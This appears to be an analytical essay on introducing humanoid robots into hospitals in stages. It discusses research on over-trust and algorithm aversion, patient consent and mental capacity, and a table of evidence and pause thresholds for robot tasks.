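In *npj Digital Medicine*, Kernbach, Brat, Topol and Rajpurkar propose introducing humanoid robots into the operating room in stages. According to CTSNet's *Humanoid Robots in the Operating Room*, the robots would begin with preclinical validation and low-risk tasks, then move to riskier assistive roles. Humanoid Guide's *Framework puts humanoid operating room robots in support roles* lists stocking supplies, preparing rooms and helping with cleaning among the early jobs. The robots would take on some tasks of scrub and circulating nurses, such as passing instruments, only after validation. The early plan excludes high-risk surgical manoeuvres.

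The four researchers accept that nobody has yet shown that humanoids are safe or beneficial in operating rooms. They would test basic skills, such as grasping and handing over objects, separately from the ability to understand instructions and finish a task under supervision. They also concede that wheeled or single-purpose machines may be safer and cheaper for well-defined jobs.

Starting with supply work limits the harm a robot can do while hospitals learn how often it falls, freezes or gets in the way. But success in an easy job is weak evidence that the robot can be trusted with a harder one. If a humanoid restocks shelves for a year without a fault, hospitals learn that it can find its way and hold boxes, but almost nothing about how hard it would grip a patient's hand. Each new job therefore needs its own evidence, and staff need to know this because they may well carry their confidence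 over from one job to the next.

### Trusting too much and too little

People can trust robots far more than the robots deserve. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people through a building, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and all 26 followed the robot's directions. In small follow-up tests, most people did not leave the way they had come in, even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

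Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) found a similar split between opinion and behaviour in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* Forty people met a home robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then made unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy but complied with it about as often. Their compliance depended more on the kind of request, including whether they could undo its effects. A hospital that only hands out questionnaires may therefore wrongly conclude that its nurses are suitably sceptical.

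People can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. On a ward, staff might stop using a robot after it spills one cup, even if they spill drinks more often themselves, and patients would then wait longer for their drinks.

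None of these experiments involved hospital staff. People have little time to think in an evacuation but can make comparisons in a forecasting task, so it is hard to predict which error would be more common at a bedside. Most of the healthcare evidence comes from small, qualitative studies. Durán and Jongsma cite a few such studies of medical AI, in which patients' reasons for accepting it included its reliability, proper training for doctors, and doctors staying involved in decisions.

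A much larger study measured care home residents' engagement with a robot rather than their trust in it. Moyle and colleagues (2017) randomised 28 Australian care facilities, with 415 residents who had dementia, to a robotic seal called PARO, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Residents looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one. This is good evidence that people with dementia can accept a robot, but PARO is a soft toy that stays in someone's lap, so a hospital can learn little from the study about whether a robot arm holding a cup deserves their trust.

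A hospital could measure its own nurses' trust by asking 20 nurses to each supervise a robot making 20 handovers to actors, four of which contain a planted error, such as the wrong patient's cup. Over-trust would be the share of the 80 errors that the nurses let through, and under-trust the share of the 320 correct handovers that they interrupt. Repeating the test with a version of the robot that makes more errors would show whether the nurses adjust their trust, as Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust requires. The nurses would catch a larger share of errors in the test than in practice, because people watch more closely when one handover in five goes wrong than when one in 5,000 does.

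### Consent, and the right to say no

Humanoid Guide reports that the operating room proposal calls for informed consent covering what the robot will do and how much autonomy it has. For task B, the patient should also know who is watching, whether the robot films her, and how to stop it. For task A, the hospital cannot ask every visitor in the corridor for consent, so it has to rely on clear notices and a robot that gives way to people.

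Consent to a robot's help means little if refusing it leaves the patient much worse off. If the robot can bring water in two minutes and a nurse would take 40, a patient may accept the robot only because she is thirsty. A hospital should measure how much longer patients who refuse the robot wait for the same care, and treat a large difference as a fault in the service.

Many of the patients who might benefit have dementia. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Retaining it briefly can be enough. Because capacity is specific to each decision, a patient who cannot decide about an operation may still be able to decide whether a robot should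 bring her tea.

She may also agree and then be frightened five minutes later, when the arm approaches. The robot needs to treat a closed mouth, a turned head or a push against the arm as a refusal. Some of these will be accidental, so the robot will sometimes withdraw a drink she wanted. A nurse can fix that in a minute, whereas forcing a drink on her violates her dignity and could make her choke. After a refusal, the robot should retreat and call a person, who can find out whether she is afraid of the robot or just not thirsty.

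If a patient lacks capacity, staff decide in her best interests, taking account of her wishes and feelings. In task C, a nurse may sometimes have to turn a resisting patient to prevent a serious pressure sore. The Act permits restraint only if it is necessary to prevent harm to the patient and proportionate to that harm. The nurse judges this from moment to moment, by voice and touch. No published test shows that a VLA model can make this judgement, and until a test does, the robot should stop whenever the patient resists.

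### Conditions for trust in the three tasks

The conditions below combine the kinds of evidence described above with reasons for withdrawing trust.

| Task and condition | Evidence | Reason to withdraw trust |
|---|---|---|
| **A:** the robot stops for people in these corridors | On-site tests with walking frames and wheelchairs, then the hospital's own count of collisions | It knocks somebody over |
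| **A:** supplies it reports as delivered have arrived | Spot checks by staff | False reports exceed an agreed number |
| **B:** only patients who may drink receive a drink | Shadow running, with clinicians judging disagreements between robot and nurse | One drink reaches a patient who must not have it |
| **B:** it hands over gently and accepts refusal | Actors, then a prospective study with a nurse at the bedside | It hits a patient's face or continues after a refusal |
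| **B:** nurses notice its mistakes | Handovers with planted errors | Nurses miss more than an agreed share |
| **C:** it can bring the patient to a safe position from any point in the turn | Power cuts and sensor faults while it turns weighted dummies | It leaves a patient unsupported |
| **C:** it does not injure skin or bone | Dummies with force sensors, then a prospective study with staff at the bedside and comparison wards | A fracture, or more skin damage than on the comparison wards |
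| **All:** maker and hospital answer for it | A contract that names who investigates, and how soon | The maker changes the model without notice or withholds records |

Meeting these conditions clears one version of the model for one task on one kind of ward.

Serious events should pause the robot after a single case, even if one case is compatible with the agreed harm rate, because the cause may recur the same afternoon. Minor events need a threshold, or staff will switch the robot off after every spill. If the hospital accepts one spill in 500 drinks and the robot serves 700 drinks a week, it should expect an average of 1.4 spills a week. Under a rule that pauses the robot after five or more spills in a week, a robot performing as agreed will be paused by chance in about 1.4 per cent of weeks, or roughly once in 16 months. If the spill rate rises to one in 100, the chance of a pause within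 a week is 83 per cent.

The ward should be able to pause the robot without asking the maker. Before the robot restarts, someone independent of the maker should confirm that the investigators have found the cause of the fault and repeated every test it could have affected. If they can't find the cause, the robot can go back to carrying supplies, provided the same fault could not hurt anyone in a corridor.
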